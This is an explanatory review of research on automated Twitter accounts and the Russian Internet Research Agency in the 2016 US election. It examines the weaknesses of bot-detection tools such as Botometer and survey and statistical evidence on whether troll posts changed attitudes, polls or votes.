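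In April 2016, the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini published a list of nearly 500 suspicious accounts. Hundreds of accounts had posted the same message, which urged voters to report Ted Cruz's automated phone calls to the authorities. By Ruffini's count, the accounts on the list had sent nearly two million tweets in a month, including 400,000 about Trump, and had retweeted Trump's social media director almost 15,000 times. Identical wording from so many accounts is good evidence of automation. Most of the accounts had no followers, so they can have reached few people directly, but they could still have inflated the retweet counts that other users saw.

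Woolley and Guilbeault call this "manufacturing consensus", which means using bots to make a candidate look popular in the hope that real people will join in. They argue that ordinary citizens, rather than campaigns, probably ran most of the bots that spread propaganda in 2016. *Manufacturing Consensus* (Woolley, 2018), a dissertation that draws on more than 40 interviews, describes several such people. Woolley traced a group of near-identical conservative accounts to a retired software developer on the East Coast, who said he was just a regular person sharing political content. Another person who built bots had never learned to code and used free online services.

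The interviews also help explain why nearly all the measurements come from Twitter. A builder whom Woolley calls Mayer could run several thousand bots there but was lucky to keep 15 running on Facebook. Another builder pointed out in 2015 that Instagram's programming interface did not let software post photos. This made Instagram one of the least convenient platforms for bots, even though the IRA's memes drew the most reactions there.

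Woolley observed memes on Twitter and notes that either bots or private groups often spread them. According to a 2017 press investigation that Woolley quotes, tweeting by hand was "the cardinal rule" in the pro-Trump groups because Twitter's algorithms rewarded it. The same meme could therefore spread through software or through a few dozen people who had agreed to share it, and the two could look much alike to an outside observer.

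### Bots in the retweet network

Woolley and Guilbeault also tested whether bots had reached influential positions. Their data covered about 17 million tweets sent by 1.8 million users between November 1 and 11, and they obtained BotOrNot scores for 157,504 of those users. They flagged 15,805 of these (10%) as bots, using the usual cut-off of 0.5, but did not report what share of the tweets those accounts sent. They say the users without scores had private or deleted accounts, but that can hardly explain missing scores for more than 90% of users. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) failed to get scores for only 3.5% of nearly a million accounts.

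The researchers looked for the centre of the network by repeatedly removing the accounts with the fewest retweet connections. Nearly a third of the flagged accounts in the main network remained in layers where every account had at least ten connections. They concluded that bots had "infiltrated" the core of the discussion and could influence what people saw.

The names of the flagged accounts weaken this conclusion. The five most retweeted included @TeamTrump, the campaign's own account, and @Bikers4Trump. Woolley and Guilbeault acknowledge that BotOrNot often mistakes organisations for bots, but still count these accounts as evidence of bot influence. A voter who retweeted @TeamTrump was passing on campaign material. Some of their figures also conflict. They report that 15,904 people retweeted 695 bots, an average of about 23 or more people per bot, but give the average as about two.

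The largest group of flagged accounts that had retweeted one another contained 944 accounts for Trump's hashtags and 264 for Clinton's. The Trump group was more tightly connected than expected by chance, while the Clinton group was not. The researchers call both groups "botnets", a word that usually means accounts under common control, but mutual retweets do not establish that. Enthusiastic supporters who retweeted one another every day, as members of the War Room did, would produce the same pattern.

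### Bots and false news

*Disinformation, 'Fake News' and Influence Campaigns on Twitter* (Hindman and Barash, 2018) examined tweets linking to more than 600 websites that published fake or conspiracy news. It found 6.6 million such tweets from 454,832 accounts in the month before the election. The most active, well-connected accounts were mostly on the right. In a map of those outside the densest core, for example, 4,732 accounts belonged to the American right and 1,206 to American liberals.

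Their best-known figures on bots come from a later period, March and April 2017. They scored accounts that had repeatedly linked to these sites with Tweetbotornot, a program similar to Botometer. The program gave the 100 most-followed accounts an average 33% probability of being bots, and a random 300 of the others an average of 63%. The report's summary presents these averages as the share of accounts that "are 'bots'", which is correct only if the program's probabilities are accurate for this group. If every account scored 63%, for example, the average would be 63% even if all of the accounts were bots, or none were.

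Hindman and Barash found much better evidence of automation in the timing of one hashtag. For more than a week in late October 2016, hundreds of accounts tweeted #NoDAPL, a slogan against an oil pipeline, in unison every six hours, day and night, which people acting independently would not do. They also found over 700,000 pre-election tweets with links to a single conspiracy site, The Real Strategy, many of which seem to have come from bots. After Twitter and Reddit banned the site, they found 1,534 such tweets in a month in spring 2017. A few operators can produce a large share of the links to false news, though a link that a bot posts may have no readers.

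Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, collected 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 unreliable sites, sent between May 2016 and March 2017. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared such articles, Botometer flagged 6% as likely bots, using a cut-off of 0.5. These accounts, about 55 in all, had sent 31% of the sample's tweets with such links. With so few accounts, a handful of very active ones could have changed that share considerably. Among 961 of the most active sharers, Botometer flagged 33%. The researchers did not compare the candidates, but they found likely bots promoting successful sites on both the left and the right.

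For the 1,000 most widely shared articles, likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. This early push may help an article spread, as the researchers suggest, but the same pattern would appear if websites automatically tweeted their own new articles, whether or not those tweets affected later sharing. Likely bots also tended to mention users with many followers. One account sent @realDonaldTrump 19 tweets with the same false claim about millions of illegal votes.

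People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people. When Shao and colleagues removed the most bot-like accounts from a model of the network, the spread of these articles fell sharply. That drop is an upper limit on what a ban could achieve, because the model doesn't account for anyone else sharing the articles instead.

None of these studies measured images. The Oxford memo and the two other studies of election conversation counted tweets with certain hashtags or keywords, while Hindman and Barash, like Shao and colleagues, counted links to articles. The first group counted a tweet with a meme only if its text contained one of those terms, and the second only if it linked to a listed site. So even if bots sent a fifth of election tweets, they did not necessarily send a fifth of the memes.

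### When most of the flagged accounts are people

When bots are rare, even an accurate test can flag more people than bots. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 accounts are bots, and that a test catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the people. It will flag 4,500 of the 5,000 bots and 4,750 of the 95,000 people, so only 49% of the 9,250 flagged accounts are bots. Counting every flagged account as a bot would put the share of bots at 9.25%, almost twice the true share.

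The same test gives very different results as the true share changes:

| True share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Bots among flagged accounts | Share a researcher would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5,000 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% | 9.3% |
| 15% | 13,500 | 4,250 | 76% | 17.8% |

A researcher who knows the test's error rates can correct the count:

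true share = (share flagged − share of people wrongly flagged) / (share of bots caught − share of people wrongly flagged)

In the example, this is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05. But the error rates have to come from the same kind of accounts, and Botometer's varied widely. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, report that at a cut-off of 0.5 it flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that its makers had added those politicians to the training data in the meantime. In May 2019 it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and missed 61% of the bots in a public collection.

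Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer more systematically in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They scored 4,134 accounts, including politicians and openly labelled bots, every day for three months. They weighted the results as if 15% of Twitter accounts were bots and applied a strict cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier German study had used. Of the accounts above that cut-off, 41% belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. Scores also changed over the three months, with 27% of the bots in their own new collection above the cut-off on some days and below it on others.

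Botometer's makers had reported that a randomly chosen bot will score higher than a randomly chosen person 94% of the time. That figure is compatible with these results because it does not depend on how rare bots are, and so does not measure how many of the flagged accounts are people.

Gallwitz and Kreil add that counting bots this way is circular, because choosing a sensible cut-off requires knowing roughly how common bots are, which is what the study is meant to find out. They also criticise the training data, in which some accounts were labelled bots because they had joined "follow trains", where activists follow one another to gain followers. A program trained on such examples may classify a keen Trump supporter as a bot.

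They also repeated the German study, which had estimated that 9.9% of the parties' Twitter followers were bots in 2017. Using the same cut-off in 2019, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand, as part of a wider check of several hundred, and found no social bots, which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. They concluded that research of this kind had "just investigated false positives".

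This criticism is overstated for the 2016 campaign. Party followers include many people who hardly ever tweet, whereas Bessi and Ferrara scored the busiest accounts in an election. The #NoDAPL accounts were plainly automated, and Twitter used its own records to identify the 50,000 automated accounts linked to Russia. But the criticism does seriously weaken the percentage estimates, because nobody knows how many of the accounts flagged in 2016 belonged to people.

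According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, the makers of Botometer replied that some of the German politicians in the test might really have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked the 27 politicians the program had flagged and found that one had, by setting up her account to repeat her Facebook posts. Most of the others had not been tweeting. The makers also released a new version, which the two critics accept is better, and they warn on their website against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for researchers, still recommends Botometer as one of the best tools available but advises repeating the analysis with several cut-offs.

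Shao and colleagues, whose laboratory developed the program, had done this and reached the same conclusions each time. This check is useful, but it cannot detect a fault in the score itself. If the program mistakes busy activists for bots, it may still count them as bots at every reasonable cut-off. The warning about arbitrary scores also came too late for much of the early research, including Bessi and Ferrara's, although Ferrara had helped to develop the program.

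Cut-offs are also hard to compare between studies. *#DebateNight* (2018), which scored 1.45 million users who tweeted about the first presidential debate, used 0.6. *Red Bots Do It Better* used 0.3, because the program's makers had recalibrated it and 0.3 now matched the old 0.5. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) labelled accounts with middling scores "unknown", which is more honest than forcing them into a category.

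### Cyborgs and paid staff

Some accounts have no correct label, because "bot" and "human" are both partly right. A campaigner might write ten tweets every evening and let software retweet three politicians all night. Botometer bases its score largely on an account's latest tweets, up to 200 of them in the study by Shao and colleagues, so the sample may contain mostly the person's work or mostly the software's, depending on when a researcher checks. Better training data would not make either label correct.

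After the Oxford team reported one account as highly automated, its owner, an American developer, contacted Woolley. The account had produced hundreds of thousands of messages and tweeted nearly every second. He objected that a real person was behind it, that the tweets expressed his own opinions, and that the software only kept the account active at all hours. His account should count as a bot when measuring how much of Twitter's traffic came from software, but it should be treated as a person's when judging whether the opinions were sincere.

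Other operators combined software and people to avoid detection. After the election, Woolley learned of accounts used to introduce political stories into groups of real users, controlled sometimes by a person and sometimes by a program. Once the users began sharing a story, the operators withdrew the accounts and often deleted them. Mayer, who claimed to have tested similar techniques, said they worked best in Facebook groups, where people talk to strangers but don't expect automation. A count of bot posts would miss most of this activity, because real users did nearly all the sharing.

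The IRA relied largely on people to run its American personas because software in 2016 could retweet, follow users and post on a schedule, but could not argue convincingly with a stranger or talk an activist into organising a rally. The company also had the money to pay staff to do this by hand. Automation was more useful to it for amplifying posts. Hindman and Barash found only 65 of the 2,752 publicly named IRA accounts in their maps, mostly because the rest had too few followers. They judged that most of the named accounts existed to promote a few prominent ones.

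### Detection since language models

Language models have enabled bots to write much more like people. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, two of Shao's co-authors, described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found it because some of the accounts had accidentally posted the model's standard refusals, which identify the writer as an AI and which a more careful operator would have filtered out. Software for detecting machine-written text could not reliably distinguish the accounts from human ones.

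Readers are no better at detecting automation. From late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. According to their draft paper, no user said they suspected that an AI had written them.

Researchers also lost free access to data in 2023, when Twitter, now X, stopped offering its programming interface for free. Botometer has since had to rely on data from before June of that year. Some researchers still use its scores. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) applied Botometer to 96,836 accounts that had endorsed false claims about cancer. A third had no score, mostly because they had disappeared or Twitter had suspended them. The researchers sensibly handled the uncertainty by repeating their calculations at 16 cut-offs, from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's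 five-point scale. But Botometer's makers trained it on older kinds of bots, so its error rate on accounts that use a current language model could be much higher than in the 2019 tests.

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders cannot reliably tell from its posts alone whether a single well-run account is a bot. They have a better chance of detecting a group, because hundreds of accounts that post at the same moments or promote the same links form a pattern even if each words its messages differently. The platforms can also see logins, devices and internet addresses, which a language model does not disguise. These records can connect accounts to one operator, but they may not show whether a person or a program wrote a particular post.

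## Exposure, attitudes and votes

A meme, whether posted by a person or a bot, could affect the election only if voters saw it and then voted differently or stayed at home. The best evidence comes from a survey that academics happened to be running during the campaign among Twitter users who had agreed to share their account names. Its results make it unlikely that the IRA's tweets had a large effect. But the survey did not cover Facebook or Instagram, where the IRA's memes drew most of their reactions.

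### What reach figures count

The best-known figure for the operation's reach is Facebook's estimate that 126 million people might have had at least one IRA post in their feeds over about two years, a period that ran well past the election. The estimate doesn't distinguish between people who scrolled past one post and people who read the IRA page Being Patriotic every day. Colin Stretch, then Facebook's general counsel, told the Senate in October 2017 that about 29 million people had received posts directly from the IRA's pages. The rest could have seen them only because other users had liked, shared or commented on them. He estimated that about one in 23,000 items in users' feeds came from the IRA.

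Twitter reported 288 million views of IRA tweets between September 1 and November 15, 2016, including repeat views by the same person. It also reported that about 1.4 million users had interacted with IRA accounts, a figure that excludes people who read the tweets without reacting. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, made an estimate more comparable to Facebook's. About 51 million American adults used Twitter, and 63% of the study's survey respondents had at least one IRA tweet in their feeds before the election, which suggests a total of 32 million people. Facebook had roughly 3.5 times as many American users, so the IRA reached a similar share of people on each platform.

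The estimate of 32 million people does not depend on how many tweets each person received. To assess effects, researchers need to know how many posts each person received, which candidate that person already preferred, and whether and how the person voted in November.

### A survey linked to Twitter feeds

The polling company YouGov interviewed the survey's 1,496 respondents three times, first in April 2016, before the parties had chosen their nominees, and last in late October. After the election, it asked them whether they had voted and for whom.

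Eady and colleagues reconstructed each respondent's feed by listing every account the respondent followed and collecting what those accounts had tweeted or retweeted in the eight months before the election, about 1.2 billion posts. They then searched these posts for tweets from the accounts that Twitter had attributed to the IRA. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, that the team had not planned this and realised only after the disclosures that it already had the data.

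The method measures potential exposure, because Twitter has never told researchers which tweets a person saw. Someone who follows 10,000 accounts and logs in once a month will miss nearly everything they post. But the researchers could find IRA tweets that reached respondents through a friend's retweet. By election day, retweets accounted for 75–80% of the exposures, so a study that counted only the IRA's own followers would have missed most of the audience, including people who saw @TEN_GOP, the fake Tennessee Republican account, through retweets by Donald Trump Jr. or the Trump adviser Kellyanne Conway.

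The feeds contained 786,634 posts from foreign influence campaigns, of which about 86%, or roughly 680,000, were Russian. A tiny group of respondents received most of them. Dividing the totals by the number of people in each group gives these rough averages:

| Respondents | People | Share of Russian posts | Posts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 15 | 70% | 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | 1,400 |
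| Other 90% | 1,346 | 2% | 10 |

The 15 most exposed people had nearly 140 IRA posts a day in their feeds, presumably because they followed many accounts that constantly retweeted the trolls. The 90% of respondents with the least exposure averaged about ten posts in eight months. Exposure to ordinary political content was much less concentrated: the top 1% of respondents received 24% of the posts from news media and 37% of those from politicians.

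In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about four IRA posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The IRA average is misleading because the median was zero. Over the eight months, the IRA supplied about one in every 1,800 posts that respondents could have seen. These counts treat all posts as equal, and one shocking picture may stay with a reader longer than a dozen headlines, but most respondents had hardly any IRA pictures in their feeds.

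Strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Eady and colleagues also found that exposure rose with the strength of people's attachment to the Republican Party in a model that adjusts for age, sex and similar characteristics. The model also reduces the influence of extreme cases, which matters because a few of the 15 heaviest recipients could have driven the average. They found no similar rise among strong Democrats, whom the trolls might have hoped to turn against Clinton. The tweets therefore went mostly to people who needed little persuasion to vote for Trump.

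### Comparing people with their earlier answers

People who received many IRA tweets were more Republican to begin with, so it would prove nothing to find that more of them voted for Trump. Eady and colleagues instead measured how much each person changed. In simplified form, their model is:

later answer − April answer = α + β × log(IRA posts + 1) + controls + error

If a lifelong Republican rated support for a border wall at 80 out of 100 in April and 85 in October, the model uses only the change of 5, which leaves out whatever made this person favour a wall in the first place. The coefficient β measures whether people with more IRA posts in their feeds changed more than others. The logarithm keeps the 15 heaviest recipients from dominating the result, because going from 0 posts to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 120. The researchers also ran a version that recorded only whether a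 person had received any IRA posts.

Subtracting the April answer removes stable differences between people, but not the effects of events in their lives during the campaign. If someone lost a job in June, blamed trade with China and then started following angrier accounts, the effect of the job loss could appear in the model as an effect of the trolls.

The researchers examined 18 attitudes, consisting of respondents' own positions on eight issues and general ideology, and how far apart they placed Trump and Clinton on each. Two of the 36 coefficients were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither indicated that exposure made people see the candidates as further apart.

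### What equivalence testing rules out

A non-significant result may mean only that the study was too small. Equivalence testing addresses this by checking whether the data can rule out an effect of a certain size. Researchers choose a limit, here 0.2 standard deviations, and test separately whether they can reject an effect of +0.2 or more and an effect of −0.2 or less. If they can reject both at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and +0.2.

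In an invented example, two studies each estimate an effect of 0.05. One has a standard error of 0.05, so its 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13 and the study passes. The other has a standard error of 0.12 and an interval from −0.15 to 0.25. Neither result is significant, but only the more precise study is evidence that the effect is small.

Eady and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 attitudes, and the average estimates were much smaller, at 0.05 to 0.06. This is good evidence against the idea that the tweets transformed people's opinions. But the 0.2 limit is high enough to include effects like that of hidden chatbot instructions, which moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations in an experiment. The researchers also cite a large field experiment in which issue advertisements moved attitudes by about 0.01, an effect too small for their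 survey to detect.

### From Twitter users to Wisconsin

Eady and colleagues used their model to predict respondents' votes twice, once with their actual exposure to IRA tweets and once with no exposure. Actual exposure was associated with a change in Trump's vote of −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78). For a broader measure that also counted people who abandoned their preferred candidate for a third party or did not vote, the estimate was −0.4.

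The negative numbers do not mean that the trolls hurt Trump. The researchers scored a switch from Clinton to Trump as +1, the opposite switch as −1 and no change as 0. Someone who already preferred Trump in April could therefore score only 0 or −1, and the people most exposed to IRA tweets tended to be strong Republicans. A model that accounted for each person's April preference gave much the same result.

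They then compare the estimate with Trump's 0.77-point win in Wisconsin. They write that the predicted effect was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations, but that limit is 0.78 in their own interval, just above the Wisconsin margin. They also call Wisconsin Trump's closest win, although Michigan (0.23 points) and Pennsylvania (0.72) were closer. Wisconsin is still the right benchmark for the election as a whole, because Clinton needed all three states to win.

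An effect on Twitter users cannot be set directly against a state's margin, however, because only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. It has to be multiplied by 0.21 if everyone else was unaffected. It also has to be doubled, because a voter who switches from Clinton to Trump takes one vote from her total and adds one to his. For the top of the interval, this gives:

0.78 × 0.21 × 2 ≈ 0.33 points

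This is a share of all adults. If two-thirds of them voted, it equals about half a percentage point of the votes cast. So if Wisconsin's Twitter users resembled the national sample, the direct effect of the tweets would have been too small to reverse the result there, even at the top of the interval.

The same arithmetic shows why the lack of Facebook data matters. Facebook had about 3.5 times as many users as Twitter, so an effect of 0.78 points on its users would have shifted the margin by more than a point. The Twitter results give no reason to expect such an effect, but they cannot rule it out.

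Eady and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their study. They did not assign exposure at random, so they do not claim to have measured cause and effect. They relied on Twitter's list of IRA accounts, the basis for which Twitter did not explain. Their estimates mostly describe heavily exposed users, and the same tweets might have affected undecided voters differently. They also did not examine images and videos, so the study does not test the effect of memes. It counted a tweet with a sarcastic picture of Clinton and a line of text about the weather as one exposure each.

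Many people ignored these cautions when the study appeared. According to CJR, a journalism magazine, the commentator Glenn Greenwald treated it as proof that the whole Russia story was a "deranged and unhinged" conspiracy theory. The *Esquire* writer Jack Holmes objected that studying Twitter was like studying "a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River". Holmes had a point about the size of the platforms, but Greenwald's conclusion does not follow, because the researchers started from the premise that the IRA had interfered.

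### Interactions in late 2017

An earlier study had also found no effect, though it began too late to cover the campaign. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, used two surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats from October and November 2017. About 19% of them had interacted with an IRA account at some time. The study defined interaction broadly, as liking or retweeting a troll, following one, or having a friend who mentioned one.

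The main analysis compared 44 people who first interacted with a troll between the two surveys with 1,106 who did not. It found no significant change in any of six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, views on issues and the number of political accounts people followed. With only 44 people in one group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

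Bail and colleagues partly made up for this by using older survey answers to follow people's self-described ideology between February 2016 and April 2018. This raised the number who had interacted with trolls to 213, of whom 67 had done so at least three times. They still found no sign that these people had moved towards the extremes. But ideology is one of the harder things to change, and the study did not examine voting.

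The people most likely to interact with trolls were those who mainly followed political accounts from their own side. Republicans were somewhat more likely to interact with them than Democrats, but the difference was not significant. The ninefold gap in the 2016 survey concerned exposure, and a tweet can appear in a Republican's feed hundreds of times without the person responding to it. Even among people who did interact with trolls, these contacts made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

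### Before and after contact

In *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact*, Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2021) identified 837,688 users whom IRA accounts had mentioned, retweeted or replied to, and focused on those who had received all three kinds of contact. Removing likely bots, accounts that mostly did not tweet in English and accounts with too little data left 4,895 people. The researchers compared each person's tweets before and after the first contact.

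Activity rose in every group. Users with fewer than 5,000 followers who had replied to or mentioned an IRA account went from an average of 430 tweets a month to 580. Their mentions of Trump's account rose from 6.9 a month to 16.8, and of Clinton's from 2.2 to 4.4. The paper gives the increase in Trump mentions as 65.5%, but its averages imply 142%. Their tweets also became slightly more negative, moving from 0.023 to 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1.

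The IRA first contacted most of these users in 2015, so the following year ran into the presidential campaign, when Twitter users in general were talking more about Trump and Clinton. Dutta and colleagues compared them with 8,023 random users and found the contacted users more active and more negative. But they did not assign the random users imaginary contact dates and compare their tweets before and after, which would have shown how much of the rise happened anyway. Among users who never responded to the IRA and had at least 5,000 followers, mentions of Trump more than tripled, from 1.6 a month to 5.7, which also suggests another cause.

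The IRA's choice of targets could explain much of the rest. Its staff wanted to reach people who argued about politics, so they had an obvious reason to retweet someone who had just started doing so. Dutta and colleagues state that they did not establish causation.

### Retweets, polls and betting odds

Ruck (2019), in *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*, compared weeks instead of people. The method, vector autoregression, tests whether one series of numbers helps to predict another after allowing for the second series' own past. With a lag of one week, the part concerning Trump looks like this:

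Trump's polls this week = a + b × (his polls last week) + c × (IRA retweets last week) + error

Ruck's team found that retweets of the trolls' posts reliably helped to predict the following week's polls, beyond what the current week's polls could predict, for Trump but not for Clinton. An extra 25,000 retweets in a week predicted a rise of about one point for Trump. The result held when they allowed for the popularity of Trump's own account. In a later article, Ruck suggested that the trolls had mobilised conservatives who would never have voted for Clinton, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this had affected the outcome.

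In The Washington Post's *No, Russian Twitter trolls didn’t demonstrably push Trump’s poll numbers higher* (2019), the columnist Philip Bump found several problems with the claim that they had. The average number of retweets of the IRA's tweets explained only about 27% of the variation in Trump's polls. Trump had polled just as well in late 2015, when the IRA's tweets attracted few retweets. Both retweets and poll numbers peaked in mid-July 2016, around the Republican convention, when more people were talking about Trump for reasons unrelated to the IRA.

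The size of the predicted effect is also hard to believe. The IRA's most retweeted tweet before the election had 97,498 retweets. At Ruck's rate, those would have raised Trump's support by almost four points if they had all come in one week. In that tweet, a troll posing as a liberal Black woman posted a video with a comment about the pain in another woman's voice.

Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, used Russian holidays to separate the trolls' influence from that of American news. The IRA's English tweets fell by 35% on holidays such as Victory Day, when its staff took time off, and these dates should have no other connection with an American election. On 15 such holidays between late 2014 and the 2016 vote, the Republican candidates' chance of winning, according to prices on the betting site PredictIt, fell by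 about 0.9 points, and the Democrats' chance rose by about the same amount. US holidays had no such effect.

This is the best evidence that the trolling helped Trump, but it is fragile because it rests on only fifteen days, and there was other American news on those days. March 8, 2016, for example, was both International Women's Day and the date of the Michigan primary. At least six of the holidays fell before Trump had entered the race. It is also unclear why traders would react within a day to a temporary drop in tweets that most Americans never saw.

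Even if the effect was real, a change in betting odds can reflect a much smaller change in the expected vote. If traders think the race is even and forecasts of the final margin are typically wrong by about three percentage points, a shift of less than a tenth of a point in the expected margin is enough to lower a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 49%.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compare. A party convention that raises Trump's support everywhere will affect the results of a study that compares different weeks, or the same people before and after an event. Its effect should largely cancel out in the 2016 survey, because people with and without IRA tweets in their feeds experienced the same convention. But if the trolls influenced television coverage and so reached everyone, the survey would not detect that effect, because people with no IRA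 tweets in their feeds would have changed their minds too.

### Jamieson's case

In *Cyberwar*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the fullest argument that Russia affected the result (Jamieson, 2018). She concludes that it probably did, though this is not certain. The book covers the whole operation, and the stolen Democratic emails are at least as important to its argument as the IRA's posts.

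Jamieson's argument centers on press coverage. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which she directs, the trolls aided Trump on social media while WikiLeaks's releases of the hacked emails changed what journalists covered. Jamieson traces the emails into October's news and the last two presidential debates. The book's appendices use survey data to examine how opinions of the candidates changed that month, whether watching those debates affected judgments of the candidates' character, and whether such changes were associated with changes in voting intention.

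Each step is reasonable, and the debates reached a larger audience than any IRA page. But the last step is a correlation from October, when voters also heard a tape of Trump boasting about groping women and learned that the FBI was looking at more of Clinton's emails. Someone who came to distrust Clinton that month may have had several reasons, only some of which involved Russian interference.

The surveys of Twitter users do not refute Jamieson, partly because they did not examine the emails and partly because the election was so close. Trump won the presidency by about 78,000 votes across three states. If about half that many Trump voters, spread across those states in the right proportions, had chosen Clinton instead, she would have won. That is about 0.3% of the people who voted there, equivalent to four or five people in a survey of 1,496. A survey of that size could not reliably detect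 such a change.

For the same reason, many other factors could have decided the election, even ones with small effects. The New York Journal of Books describes a rival view, that everything that happened in the campaign, including Russian interference, moved the popular vote by only about a third of a percentage point from what underlying conditions would have predicted. If that is right, the IRA's memes can account for only a fraction of that shift.

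### Discouraged Black voters

Changing a result by keeping Clinton supporters at home takes twice as many people as persuading them to switch to Trump, since each one who stays home takes a vote from her without adding one to his total. But a troll may find discouraging voters easier, because a disappointed voter does not have to start liking the other candidate.

The broader measure in the 2016 survey, which included people who did not vote, showed no effect in Trump's favour. This is weak evidence about Black voters, because they were a minority of the respondents and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. The survey also did not cover Facebook or Instagram, and the IRA aimed most of its calls to boycott the election at Black users of those platforms.

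Turnout among Black Americans fell from about 67% in 2012 to 60% in 2016, according to the Census Bureau's surveys. Barack Obama's absence from the ballot is a simpler explanation than a successful suppression campaign, although the timing fits both. Turnout returned to roughly its level in 2004, before his first campaign. Several states had also introduced stricter voting rules. The IRA could still have contributed a small part of the decline, but nobody has found a way to separate its effect from the other causes.

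Researchers could study effects on turnout better than effects on persuasion, because American states record who voted, though not for whom. Bail and colleagues suggest linking their own data to those records. It would be more useful to link the records to people who had Blacktivist or Woke Blacks in their feeds, but only the owner of Facebook and Instagram could identify those people. Reactions to individual posts give little sign of a large effect, and even the trial over the American text-to-vote hoax produced no proof that anyone lost a vote.

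### Press coverage

The IRA also reached people who never used social media, because journalists quoted its accounts. *The Twitter Exploit* (2018) found IRA tweets embedded in 116 articles published during and after the election by 32 of the 33 major American news outlets examined. Robert Mueller's report also noted that the press had presented such tweets as the reactions of real Americans.

This is a gap in the Twitter studies, which count an IRA tweet when a friend retweets it but not when it appears in a newspaper. But 116 articles are very few among all those that 33 large outlets published, and a quotation from a supposed voter is seldom the main point of a story. Tucker told Hendrix that anyone who found a prominent example should compare it with all the other news that people saw during the campaign. A fair test would be whether the tweets changed which subjects journalists covered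 or how they covered them, which a count of embedded tweets cannot show.

### Distrust of elections

The trolls may have had another effect once the public learned about them. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign "may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". If people believe that a few hundred employees in St Petersburg could decide a presidential election, they may find it easier to believe that someone else stole the next one. Tucker told Hendrix that this could have helped Trump's false claims of fraud in 2020, but he called the idea speculation and doubted that the Russians had planned it.

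Some Americans came to doubt that Trump's victory was legitimate. A connection with distrust of the 2020 result is less obvious, because those who blamed Russia for 2016 were mostly Democrats, while those who believed Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election were mostly Republicans. The idea that elections are easy to steal might have spread from Democrats to Republicans, or Republicans might have resented four years of accusations and felt entitled to make their own. But Trump was already calling the system rigged before the 2016 vote, when hardly anyone had heard of Russia's Internet Research Agency, and supporters of a losing candidate often distrust the count even without foreign interference.
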